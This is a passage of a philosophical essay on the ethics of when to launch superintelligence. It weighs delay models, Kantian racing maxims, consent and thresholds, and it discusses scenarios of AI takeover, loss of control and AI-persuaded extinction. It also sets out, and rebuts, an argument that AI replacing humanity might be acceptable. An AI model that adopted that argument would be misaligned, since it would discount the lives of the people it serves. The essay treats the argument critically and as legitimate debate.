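The present-person model's recommendation was 9.4 years. Binder uses the 0.1% figure as an example. The lowest figure is an upper estimate of the danger from natural disasters alone. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites it from research on the long-run historical record. Hardly anyone thinks the total danger is that low in a world with nuclear weapons.

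The two views differ most when safety work is slow. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year, launching immediately is best under the present-person model. Binder's rule, with a 0.1% background risk, gives a wait of 170 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. An impersonal consequentialist counts those deaths as a loss, but a very small one compared with the value of the future. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt the impersonal view, or at least to give it only partial weight.

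Background dangers still limit how long it makes sense to wait. If they carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity has an even chance of dying out within 693 years, so someone with a 50% chance of a successful launch today should never plan to wait longer than that, however good safety research might become. If the background risk never goes away, launching eventually is better than never launching, because waiting forever also ends in extinction.

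*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same condition to the final months of AI development, when the AI systems already in use are the main danger during a pause. The model covers 18 months of development at full speed, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. A one-month pause at the start, with safety research keeping its usual share of computing power, would lower that chance to about 72%. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the existing system is dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. The model takes its inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the pattern is more informative than the exact month.

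### Growing out of danger

If some danger comes from living at a particular level of technology, it may be safer to move through that level quickly. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but bring the safer period sooner.

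The total risk is the area under a curve of yearly risk. Suppose people must pass through fifty years' worth of technological progress at a risk of 0.2% a year. At normal speed, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. At double speed, it is 4.9%, because they spend only 25 years in danger. People also become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

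The benefit can be modest. In one illustration, current risk is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Their argument against standing still is stronger. If technology stops at a level that carries any constant danger, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

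The basic result is harder to apply to faster AI because it assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up, including vaccines and government competence. When dangerous technology speeds up while protections improve at their own pace, the result can reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration cuts the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero. Speeding up AI capabilities while safety research and regulation lag looks more like this example than like balanced growth.

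Launching superintelligence also poses a transition risk, a danger that comes from taking a step. Hurrying changes only the date of the danger if each step is equally dangerous at any speed, but it raises the total if hurried steps are more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the overall effect is ambiguous, and their results about wealth assume that governments respond to danger optimally. In a December 2025 version of their paper, they nonetheless conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025). They argue, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that even if fast experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, some growth remains safer than none as long as existing technology carries any risk.

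The forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* includes the objection that the argument may fail if the risk curve peaks very high, as it might for AGI, and that more spending on safety could flatten the peak without slowing growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly favours redirecting some scientific effort towards safety over slowing science down. The growth models are a good argument against freezing technology for ever, but they offer little support for launching a particular dangerous system before its developers have made it as safe as they can.

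### Jones's planner

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies a planner who can use AI to make everyone richer at some risk of extinction. In his first model, each year that AI runs raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. The planner chooses how long to run it.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. The expected loss is 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner starts the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the risk were 2% a year, the expected loss would be 12% at the start,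 and the planner would never start the AI.

How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so people can always become much better off. At γ = 2, welfare has a ceiling, and in Jones's calibration even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is now.

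A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk when the planner adopts AI, and allows AI to halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. (The model simplifies by giving everyone a constant 1% yearly risk of dying without AI.) Jones found:

| Curvature of utility | Best running time | Total extinction risk over that time | Highest acceptable one-time risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable one-time risk, faster growth and halved mortality |
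|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 40 years | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At γ = 1 the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make consumption 55 times higher, but at γ = 2 the planner stops once consumption has risen 57%. Even an immediate jump to infinite consumption would then justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 7%. Longer lives make much more difference than wealth, because a lower death rate offsets extinction risk directly and isn't limited by the ceiling on welfare.

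A planner who gives the distant future more weight becomes more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but less cautious if AI also halves mortality, since every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and raises it from about 30% to 91% in the second. Jones gives a simpler example in which doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50% risk.

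These figures are compatible with Bostrom's claim that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth a long delay, because Jones's planner chooses between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Refusing AI deprives every future generation of its benefits, whereas waiting ten years forgoes only ten years' worth. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to apply the cutoffs only once safety work can lower the risk no further. Houlden extended the model to pauses in a commentary, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, and after fixing a coding error in August 2025 found that pauses of some length are optimal in certain cases.

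Jones's models, like Bostrom's, give extinction no weight beyond the deaths involved. He notes that many people would disagree, and that treating extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risks.

### If AI replaced humanity

One objection to the case for delay accepts that future generations matter but denies that they have to be human. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to build a future, but an AI that killed or displaced humanity might go on to settle the galaxy. If AIs can have good lives, that future might contain as much welfare as a human one, and a utilitarian should give welfare the same weight whether humans or AIs experience it. On this view, the usual argument for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

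Critics who argue this way accept that a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed. But if the distant future would be roughly as good with or without a takeover, the interests of people alive now decide the matter, and under the present-person models those interests can favour speed. The critics compare a takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, but the next generation does not usually kill the previous one.

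Defenders of delay reply that nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children", which describes a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it. Even conscious AIs might pursue goals unrelated to anyone's welfare, or create minds that suffer.

The argument for delay holds even if we are quite uncertain about the value of an AI civilisation. Suppose AI successors have a 50% chance of being conscious and that, if they are, their civilisation would be half as good as a human one. Their future is then worth a quarter of a human future on average, so a takeover loses three-quarters of the value instead of all of it. A year's delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk of takeover by little more than a billionth. The result would reverse only if an AI civilisation were about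 as good as a human one on average, or better.

The critics answer that it might well be. Many people who worry about AI risk also believe that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which would make conscious AI likely. The critics also see no more evidence that AI values would be worse than that they would be better, and say that assuming the worst is a bias towards humans. This goes too far, because most humans care at least somewhat about suffering and happiness, and killing eight billion people would be fairly strong evidence that an AI does not.

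Even complete ignorance about the value of an AI civilisation would be a reason to wait. Suppose it would be worth either nothing or twice as much as a human one, with equal odds. Its average value is then the same as a human civilisation's, so a utilitarian who had to choose today would be indifferent. If a century of study could settle the question, people could choose the better future and get 1.5 times as much value on average, while losing a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Waiting preserves this option, which extinction would destroy.

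The option has value only if people would use it well. Humans might refuse to share power with AIs even if they discovered that AIs would build a better world, and the critics worry that delay would entrench mediocre human values. But AIs could flourish without humans disappearing, since a human civilisation could create conscious AIs and treat them well.

People can also delay some irreversible steps after superintelligence arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a time, so that people could use superintelligence to think about how to govern space. That would preserve some choices without delaying AI, but it would not help if the AI had already escaped human control or a small group had already used weaker AI to seize power.

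### Whether a safe launch secures a long future

Astronomical figures assume that humanity, if it survives the present danger, will go on surviving for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that lowering present risk is usually less valuable when that risk is high, because a high risk that persists leaves only a short future to save.

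If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century forever, it can expect to survive four more full centuries. Eliminating this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1% every century, eliminating this century's risk also adds just one century, raising the expectation from 99 to 100.

An astronomical gain requires assuming that risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad considers poorly supported. Thorstad (2024) adds in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing existential risk far below the leading estimates. People who expect superintelligence have a more specific reason than most to be optimistic, since it might permanently prevent wars and pandemics. But it might also create new dangers, and Binder's model simply assumes that a successful launch ends the peril.

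*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. Even a 1% chance of lasting that long amounts to ten million expected years. The reply also questions the common assumption that extinction risk is 0.1% per year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect about 1,000 more years if the annual risk is 0.1%, and about 10,000 if it is 0.01%. Someone who finds these two estimates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of about 0.018% would give the same expectation, and that is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

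Thorstad's objection reduces how much the future outweighs people alive now. If the future is worth a few centuries instead of a billion years, the deaths during a 170-year wait no longer look negligible. The objection doesn't change Binder's waiting times, because a shorter future makes early and late launches less valuable in the same proportion.

Discounting shortens the wait. A planner who values each year 1% less than the year before treats an endless future as worth about 100 present years, so a year's delay loses about a hundredth of that value. Binder's rule adds the discount rate to the background extinction rate. With a 50% starting risk, 10% yearly safety progress and no background risk, the best wait is about 17 years at a 1% discount rate and 8 years at 3%.

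It is reasonable to discount future benefits because humanity may not survive to enjoy them, but the background extinction rate already accounts for that. Valuing people less just because they live later is much harder to defend. If we discount for this reason at 1% a year, a death 200 years from now counts for about a seventh of a death today. Ord says that a case for progress built on such impatience amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Thorstad's outline of *High risk, low reward* suggests that his argument makes this kind of discounting less necessary, since persistent danger already keeps the distant future from outweighing every other concern.

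### Delays that never end, and effects nobody can foresee

For people alive today, delaying superintelligence by 150 years is about as bad as banning it permanently. On the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, the ban is far worse. The delay would lose almost nothing of value, while the ban could itself be an existential catastrophe and would leave people exposed to every danger that superintelligence could have removed.

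Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, in which case humanity would never achieve much. The chance of a good future would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, compared with 80% from launching now. If the chance of a permanent delay were above about 11%, delaying would do more harm than good. An impersonal consequentialist should therefore care more about whether anyone can end a delay than about how long it lasts.

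*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. It admits that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but says the current path creates more. By Bostrom's arithmetic, decades of delay would sacrifice little of the future's value, but an enforcement body that outlived its purpose would sacrifice a lot.

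A broader worry is cluelessness, the philosophers' term for having no idea whether an act's distant effects are good or bad overall. A pause would change which companies survive, which countries lead and even which children are born. Most of these effects seem as likely to help as to harm, so they cancel out in an expected-value calculation. For others, there are identifiable reasons to expect benefit and to expect harm, and these are hard to weigh. For example, a pause might give governments time to prepare, or it might move research to a more secretive country.

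By Bostrom's arithmetic, if a billion years are at stake, a policy that accidentally raises extinction risk by one in a million does as much harm as postponing the future by a thousand years. The size of the future makes it very important whether a delay raises or lowers the risk, but it isn't evidence for either.

Some critics of delay respond by suspending judgement about the distant future and relying on the interests of people alive today, which they find clearer. But the present-person models face the same difficulty, because they also depend on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Extinction, unusually, has a certain long-term effect on humanity, so it is enough to know whether a pause makes extinction more or less likely over the next few decades, without tracing the pause's consequences for a million years.

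It is still uncertain whether slowing AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's scenarios, rules that limit the computing power for capability research extend the last stage of AI development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems remain in use for longer before development is complete.

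## Kantian and other duty-based ethics

Consequentialists disagree about AI timing mainly because they disagree about what a delay would achieve. For duty-based ethicists, or deontologists, knowing what a delay would achieve is not enough to decide whether it is right. A developer could predict the consequences correctly and still wrong the people it endangers. A government that stops the developer could also wrong people, even if its predictions are correct.

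### Testing the racing maxim

Kant's formula of universal law tells people to act only on a maxim that they could also will as a universal law. A complete maxim has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* follows Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in treating the formula as a procedure with four steps:

1. State the maxim.
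2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on it, as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in that world.
4. If it is, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

Kant's example of failure at the third step is a false promise to repay a loan. If everybody made such promises whenever they needed money, nobody would believe them, and the practice of promising that the borrower relies on could not exist. People therefore have a perfect duty not to make false promises, which allows no exceptions for convenience. A maxim of never helping anyone fails only at the fourth step. A world without help is conceivable, but nobody with needs of their own can rationally will it. This gives people an imperfect duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

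A common defence of rushing AI development amounts to the maxim "I will build dangerous AI quickly, because otherwise someone worse will build it first". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came close to it when he joined Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and denied that its medical and economic benefits justify such a risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway.

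In the world imagined in the second step, every developer who thinks a worse developer would otherwise win builds dangerous AI quickly. Since most developers think poorly of their rivals, nearly all of them hurry. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the United States and China in this position. Both governments understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished system.

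Universal adoption seriously undermines the maxim's purpose because hurrying, like the false promise, works only if others don't do the same. Suppose a careful company needs four years to build the system and a careless one needs three. If only the careful company halves its time, it wins after two years. If both halve their times, the careless company still wins, after 18 months, and everyone has had half as long for safety work.

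This is still not quite a contradiction. An arms race is easy to conceive, and a careful company that already leads would still finish first. Many innocent purposes also fail if everyone pursues them. For example, runners who train harder to win cannot all win.

The maxim does worse at the fourth step. The developer wants to keep AI out of worse hands so that people survive it, but people are less likely to survive if every developer races. A developer who cares about safety therefore cannot will that everyone hurry, whereas a runner can will that everyone train hard, because the race is still worth running. If that is right, nobody may act on the maxim, and the result is an imperfect duty to work for restraint, with some latitude about when and how.

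Developers may object that they have to deal with their rivals as they are, whereas Kant imagines everyone acting alike. Carlsmith considers a related argument, that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow. He doesn't think this obliges the company to shut down, because some developers plan to continue whatever others do.

*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) recounts Christine Korsgaard's view that Kant's ethics needs special principles for dealing with evil. These let people lie to a would-be murderer if honesty would make them a tool of the crime. A developer could argue that its restraint would likewise only serve the worst people in the race, assuming they really would press on. But unlike the lie, which deceives only the murderer, a hasty launch endangers everyone.

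### The same work under other descriptions

The verdict changes when the developer describes the project differently:

| Maxim | What happens if everyone adopts it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Build dangerous AI quickly so that nobody worse builds it first | Everyone hurries, and every system is less safe | Probably fails at the fourth step |
| Build powerful AI carefully in order to set a standard for others | Everyone builds carefully | Passes |
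| Hurry only while a reckless rival is close, and stop once rivals have verifiably stopped | Everyone may stop together, or everyone may keep waiting for the others to stop | Unclear |
| Build AI quickly if you are a company with this name, in this city, founded on this date | One company hurries | Passes trivially |

Engineers could write the same code under any of these maxims. For Kant, the relevant maxim is the one a person really acts on, even if another is more flattering. That rules out the last row, since no one builds AI because their company was incorporated on a particular date. Choosing between the first two rows is harder, and even scholars find it difficult to specify exactly what Kant meant by a maxim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*.

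If a company would keep hurrying even after its most reckless rival closed, the rival was never part of its maxim. Carlsmith gives an example of a bad justification that sounds like the good one: other people will build it anyway, and I want to be part of the action.

The circumstances described in a maxim also have to be real. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that even if many people are building AI very fast, that doesn't show that speed is the best strategy for each of them. People nonetheless use the word "race" to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination. A developer who includes "we are in a race" in the maxim may be assuming the claim that most needs proof.

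People who share the fear can still disagree about the description. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the technology, and Fortune (2026) reports that two current employees endorsed the warning. Carlsmith had joined the same company less than a year earlier, expecting to make its models safer. Coxon and Carlsmith could each sincerely state a maxim that passes Kant's test. The test is more useful for recognizing one's own excuses than for choosing a public policy, because outsiders cannot observe a company's maxim and a company of thousands of people may not share one.

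### Using people and endangering them

Kant's formula of humanity depends less on wording. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. This often allows using people, as when a passenger uses a taxi driver who has agreed to the trip and gets paid for it.

On most accounts, a company that launches dangerous AI does not use most of the people it endangers as means. According to one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, you use someone if you intentionally do something to or with them to achieve a goal and intend their presence or participation to help. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that bystanders will die, does not use the bystanders, because they contribute nothing to the mission. Most people whom AI endangers are in the same position, because the developers do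 not need them to be at risk and would prefer them to be safe.

There are exceptions. If a company releases a model partly to find out how it fails, the public takes part in the experiment. The people whose writing trained the model also contributed to it, though it is an open question whether using information from a person counts as using the person.

The bystanders still have a complaint, because Kant thought people can wrong others without using them, for instance by treating them with contempt. A developer that gives no weight to the lives of strangers fails to treat those strangers as ends, even if it does not use them as means. The same is true of a government that pauses AI without considering the patients who will die in the meantime.

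### What consent would require

A developer that takes the danger seriously and launches anyway is harder to judge, and consent may matter most in this case. *Never Merely as a Means* limits the relevance of consent to cases where acting without it would violate a duty that depends on it. The duty not to expose people to a serious danger of death is plausibly one such duty, since people can accept that danger for themselves, as surgical patients do.

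The simplest requirement is actual consent. Pauline Kleingeld holds that you use people merely as means unless, as a matter of principle, you make doing so conditional on their genuine agreement. If a similar rule covered exposure to danger, an AI launch would need the agreement of some eight billion people, including many infants who cannot give it, and a single refusal would block it. Häggström's proposal to require a solid global majority is far less demanding, but a majority cannot consent for the people it outvotes.

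Requiring actual consent also seems too strict in emergencies. Few people would object if a doctor enrolled an unconscious patient in a trial of the only treatment likely to save the patient's life. That exception doesn't cover a launch of superintelligence, because people are able to give or refuse consent, even if they might take a long time to do so.

A rule requiring unanimous consent would forbid delaying AI too. *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (Cato Unbound, 2017), a defence of medical freedom, quotes the philosopher Jessica Flanigan's point that people can consent to dangerous drugs but not to policies that make them die waiting. Likewise, a cancer patient never agreed to a pause in AI research. If every policy needed everyone's agreement, no policy would be permissible, and neither would the choice to have none.

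O'Neill's alternative is possible consent, which requires that people have a real opportunity to refuse. If a mechanic tricks a customer into an expensive repair, the customer cannot really refuse, because he doesn't know what he is agreeing to. Someone facing an armed mugger cannot really refuse either, because the mugger will take the money regardless. Korsgaard similarly objects to behaviour that prevents people from choosing whether to contribute to someone else's purpose. A company that hid alarming test results would deny its users and investors that choice.

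Publishing the results would end the deception, but it would not give most people, such as a farmer in Kenya, any power to stop a launch in California. Although Carlsmith chose to work at an AI company, he thinks no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone.

Critics of O'Neill object that a passer-by does nothing wrong by resuscitating a collapsed jogger, even though the jogger cannot refuse. Under one revision of her view, only those who themselves took away the other person's chance to refuse act wrongly. The company that hid its results would still be in the wrong, but a company that launched openly in a world with no means of global refusal might not be. This suggests that the revision is too permissive.

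Kant's idea of autonomy resembles the idea that citizens are free when they live under laws they made themselves, perhaps through elected representatives. A national legislature that bans superintelligence therefore has some authority over citizens who disagree, though not over foreigners. A company that launches superintelligence has no comparable authority over anyone.

Hypothetical consent depends on what people would accept if they were informed and rational. Contractualists develop this idea into a general theory of right and wrong. Bostrom's models could support an argument of this kind, but rational people in different situations would accept different things. Someone with a year to live could reasonably welcome a launch with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has only about a 0.7% chance of dying in the next ten years, so they could wait for a safer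 launch at little risk to themselves. Neither person has agreed to a launch date set by averaging their preferences.

### Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

Since neither a launch nor a delay can get everyone's consent, deontologists need another reason to treat one of them as the default. Most appeal to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for three others, but a rescuer may leave one swimmer to drown to save three.

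According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how people contribute to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. They do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it.

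A company whose AI kills people has started the sequence of events that killed them, even if nobody intended the deaths. Warren Quinn adds that people can kill through objects that act for them. In his example, a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn counts this as killing. By the same reasoning, a company that left a dangerous AI running for profit would be killing people, even if its staff only failed to switch it off.

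This classification stays the same even if a rival would have launched instead. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an assassin, Sassan, who shoots a man while a second assassin waits to do it if Sassan hesitates. Sassan still kills the man, even though the man would have died either way.

But the rival can affect whether the act is justified. Suppose Sassan's shot has a 20% chance of killing the man, the second assassin's has a 40% chance, and nobody can prevent both. The man would rather Sassan fired. D'Alessandro cites a principle from Charlotte Unruh that fits this case: when an act increases nobody's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This is probably the best duty-based defence of a careful company in a race. It fails if the company's presence makes its rivals hurry, because the company then adds to the danger.

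Delay needs the same scrutiny. A scientist who declines to work on AI, or a legislature that declines to fund the research, merely allows a cancer patient to die, because the cancer, not the delay, starts the sequence that kills the patient. A ban is different because it stops other people who were trying to help, and that seems much worse than declining to help, just as holding back a lifeguard seems much worse than refusing to swim out yourself.

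Philosophers classify such cases differently. Foot would count removing an obstacle to a fatal sequence as allowing harm. Fiona Woollard, who develops Foot's account, makes an exception where the obstacle belonged to the victim, so taking away a patient's own medicine can count as doing harm. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, counts withdrawing aid as killing if the aid was already working and needed nothing more, and as letting die if it still needed effort from the person who withdrew it.

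A government that removed an effective AI-designed drug from hospitals would therefore be killing patients, or doing something close to it. A research ban stops aid that is still unfinished, which makes it look more like letting die. But the unfinished work belongs to the researchers rather than the government, so McMahan's test doesn't clearly settle the case.

Flanigan (2018), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, argues that officials who forbid access to a drug are responsible for the resulting deaths, and that they have killed the patients instead of letting them die. Her argument applies well to medicines that AI helps to design, but less well to superintelligence. The drugs she discusses already exist, while cures from superintelligence are only a possibility. Patients who take those drugs also accept the danger for themselves, whereas launching superintelligence to obtain cures would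 endanger everyone else.

A government that bans AI research is perhaps best seen as preventing a possible rescue. Preventing a rescue takes more justification than failing to attempt one, but danger to others may provide it. A police officer would gravely wrong a patient by stopping their ambulance on an empty road, but not by stopping it from driving through a crowd, even if the patient died.

Saying "we only let them die" does not excuse indifference either. James Rachels imagined a man who plans to drown his young cousin, finds the boy already unconscious in the bath and leaves him to drown. Most people think this man is as bad as a murderer. Quinn can agree. He claims only that killing is harder to justify than letting someone die, which allows that an unjustified failure to save someone can be as bad as an unjustified killing.

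### Duties that favour speed

The Kantian duty to help others gives AI researchers a reason to hurry. Treating people as ends includes furthering the aims they have chosen, and nearly everyone wants to stay alive and to spare their family from disease. Kant also thought that people should develop their talents, and some people now have a talent for building AI.

The duty of rescue is more urgent than general benevolence. Someone who can save a drowning child with little sacrifice must do so, even if they have already given to charity that day. The obligation should presumably still hold when there are 62 million victims a year and the rescuer works at a computer. The comparison is weakest on certainty and risk, since an AI researcher cannot be sure of saving anyone and may endanger others by trying.

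Another argument against restricting AI development appeals to freedom of inquiry and enterprise. Quinn thinks that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to assistance, because people's bodies and lives would not really be their own if others could override their wishes whenever doing so did more good overall. Researchers who have harmed nobody can ask why a government may stop them from thinking, experimenting and selling what they make. Libertarians, who base morality or politics on self-ownership, would put the burden of proof on anyone proposing a ban.

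But the people an AI launch would endanger also have rights against interference. D'Alessandro notes that many libertarians accept some limits on property rights in extreme cases, such as when a hobbyist engineers a deadly virus in a garage. Freedom of inquiry therefore protects a biologist using AI to study proteins much better than it protects a company training a superintelligence it cannot control.

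### When large stakes override a duty

Perfect duties, such as the duty not to kill, usually limit imperfect ones, such as the duty to help. The duty to help lets people choose whom to help and how, a choice the duty not to kill doesn't allow, so they can nearly always help without killing anyone. A developer can help the sick by building safer medical tools or by making a powerful system less dangerous before launching it.

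This ranking does not settle the matter by itself, because a launch with a 5% risk of killing people is not a certain killing. Every act carries some risk, so a duty not to kill has to specify how much risk is acceptable. Perfect duties also constrain supporters of delay, who must not falsify a safety test to bring about a pause, even if they are convinced it would save humanity.

A well-known objection to strict deontology is that it forbids killing one innocent person even to save a million. Many deontologists therefore take a moderate view, holding that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting, but not infinitely stronger. Threshold deontologists hold that a prohibition applies unless obeying it would have bad enough consequences, in which case they reason as consequentialists do.

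Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching shows how much the strength of the constraint matters. The average person has 40 years to lose and 1,360 to gain. If a year that the launch takes away counts w times as much as a year that it adds, launching at risk p is acceptable only when

40wp < 1,360(1 − p), or p < 34/(34 + w).

| Weight of a lost year compared with a gained year | Highest acceptable risk |
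|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% |

Doubling the weight given to harm, which D'Alessandro discusses, hardly changes Bostrom's answer. A deontologist who would kill one person to save a million, but not to save a thousand, must set the limit on acceptable risk somewhere between 3.3% and 0.003%. These weights may be too high for AI, because each person would both bear the risk of the launch and stand to gain from it, as a patient does in surgery. For people who refused to accept that risk, the weights may be too low.

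The constraint can also reverse a decision about timing. Suppose the risk is 20% today, a successful launch would end ordinary deaths, and safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year. After ten years, the risk would be about 18%. Launching now would save roughly 500 million people who would otherwise die during the wait, but on average it would kill about 145 million more of the people who would have lived through the wait than a launch in ten years would. A consequentialist who counts only present lives would launch now, because that saves more than three people for each additional person killed, while a deontologist who would not kill one person to save five would wait.

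If safety work removed 10% of the risk each year, launching now would kill about a billion more of the people who could have survived the wait. No threshold could justify those deaths to save 500 million people, so both would wait.

A threshold deontologist might say that hundreds of millions of lives exceed any sensible threshold, and so favor launching in the slow case. But the stakes are just as large for the people the launch would kill. AI is unusual in that the stakes on both sides can pass almost any threshold, so threshold deontologists may end up arguing about rates of safety progress, as consequentialists do.

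### Deontologists who disagree about extinction

In a paper on which morality to build into AI systems, D'Alessandro argues that an advanced AI that followed a standard form of deontology might be dangerous. The paper is not about how fast to build AI, but the three families of deontology it examines have very different implications for speed.

The first family of views gives harms more weight than benefits. Many people who hold such views also think that we have strong reasons not to create bad lives but little or no reason to create good ones. David Benatar concludes that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out, preferably soon. D'Alessandro shows that a deontologist can reach the same conclusions without Benatar's bleak view of life, by holding that a harmful act must bring dramatically greater benefits and that ordinary lives are not good enough to meet this standard.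 Such a person would condemn an AI launch for the people it might kill but might see no loss in the absence of later generations, so the astronomical argument for delay would not persuade them.

Other philosophers think people owe humanity a kind of loyalty. Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who decide that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought we would be right to resist, even if the aliens' impartial reasoning were sound. His argument gives people a reason to oppose replacement by AI even if they cannot show that humans would create a better future.

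Consent-based deontologists object to serious harm that the victims have not accepted. They would reject an AI launch that endangered unwilling people, even at favourable odds, but they may not object to an extinction that everybody chose. D'Alessandro worries that a highly persuasive AI could talk people into choosing extinction, and that consent obtained this way would count for little. The same worry would apply to a referendum on superintelligence if voters relied on persuasive AI for advice.

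The third family rejects adding up harms across people. John Taurek argued that no one suffers the total of many people's pain, so a million deaths are no greater a harm than one. On this view, neither the yearly death toll nor human extinction has the importance that consequentialists give it. Some of these philosophers would still save the larger group, to acknowledge each extra person in it. Others would toss a coin, perhaps one weighted by the size of each group. D'Alessandro calculates that if the choice were between extinction and losing half the population, a weighted coin would favor avoiding extinction by only two to one.

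A more moderate position allows adding up harms only when they are comparable in seriousness. Enough cases of paralysis could outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. On this view, the lives that faster AI might save count in favour of speed, while cheaper software and better entertainment could not justify a death, however many people enjoyed them.

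## Virtue ethics

A developer could respect everyone's rights and still choose the wrong speed out of vanity, fear or impatience. Virtue ethicists judge such faults of character directly. Many people who argue about AI in public do the same when they complain of cowardice or recklessness.

### The mean and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle describes a virtue of character as a settled disposition to choose the mean between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. Generosity, for example, lies between wastefulness and stinginess. The mean depends on the person and the occasion, so finding it takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation and act on it.

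Aristotle's mean depends on the person and the situation, so it need not be the midpoint between two extremes. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two is too little, he says, a trainer should not automatically prescribe six, which would be too little for Milo, a champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Amodei describes Anthropic's approach as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. That may be accurate, but being between two extremes doesn't make an approach wise. The right speed for building a sufficiently dangerous system could be zero, as the right amount of food is just before surgery.

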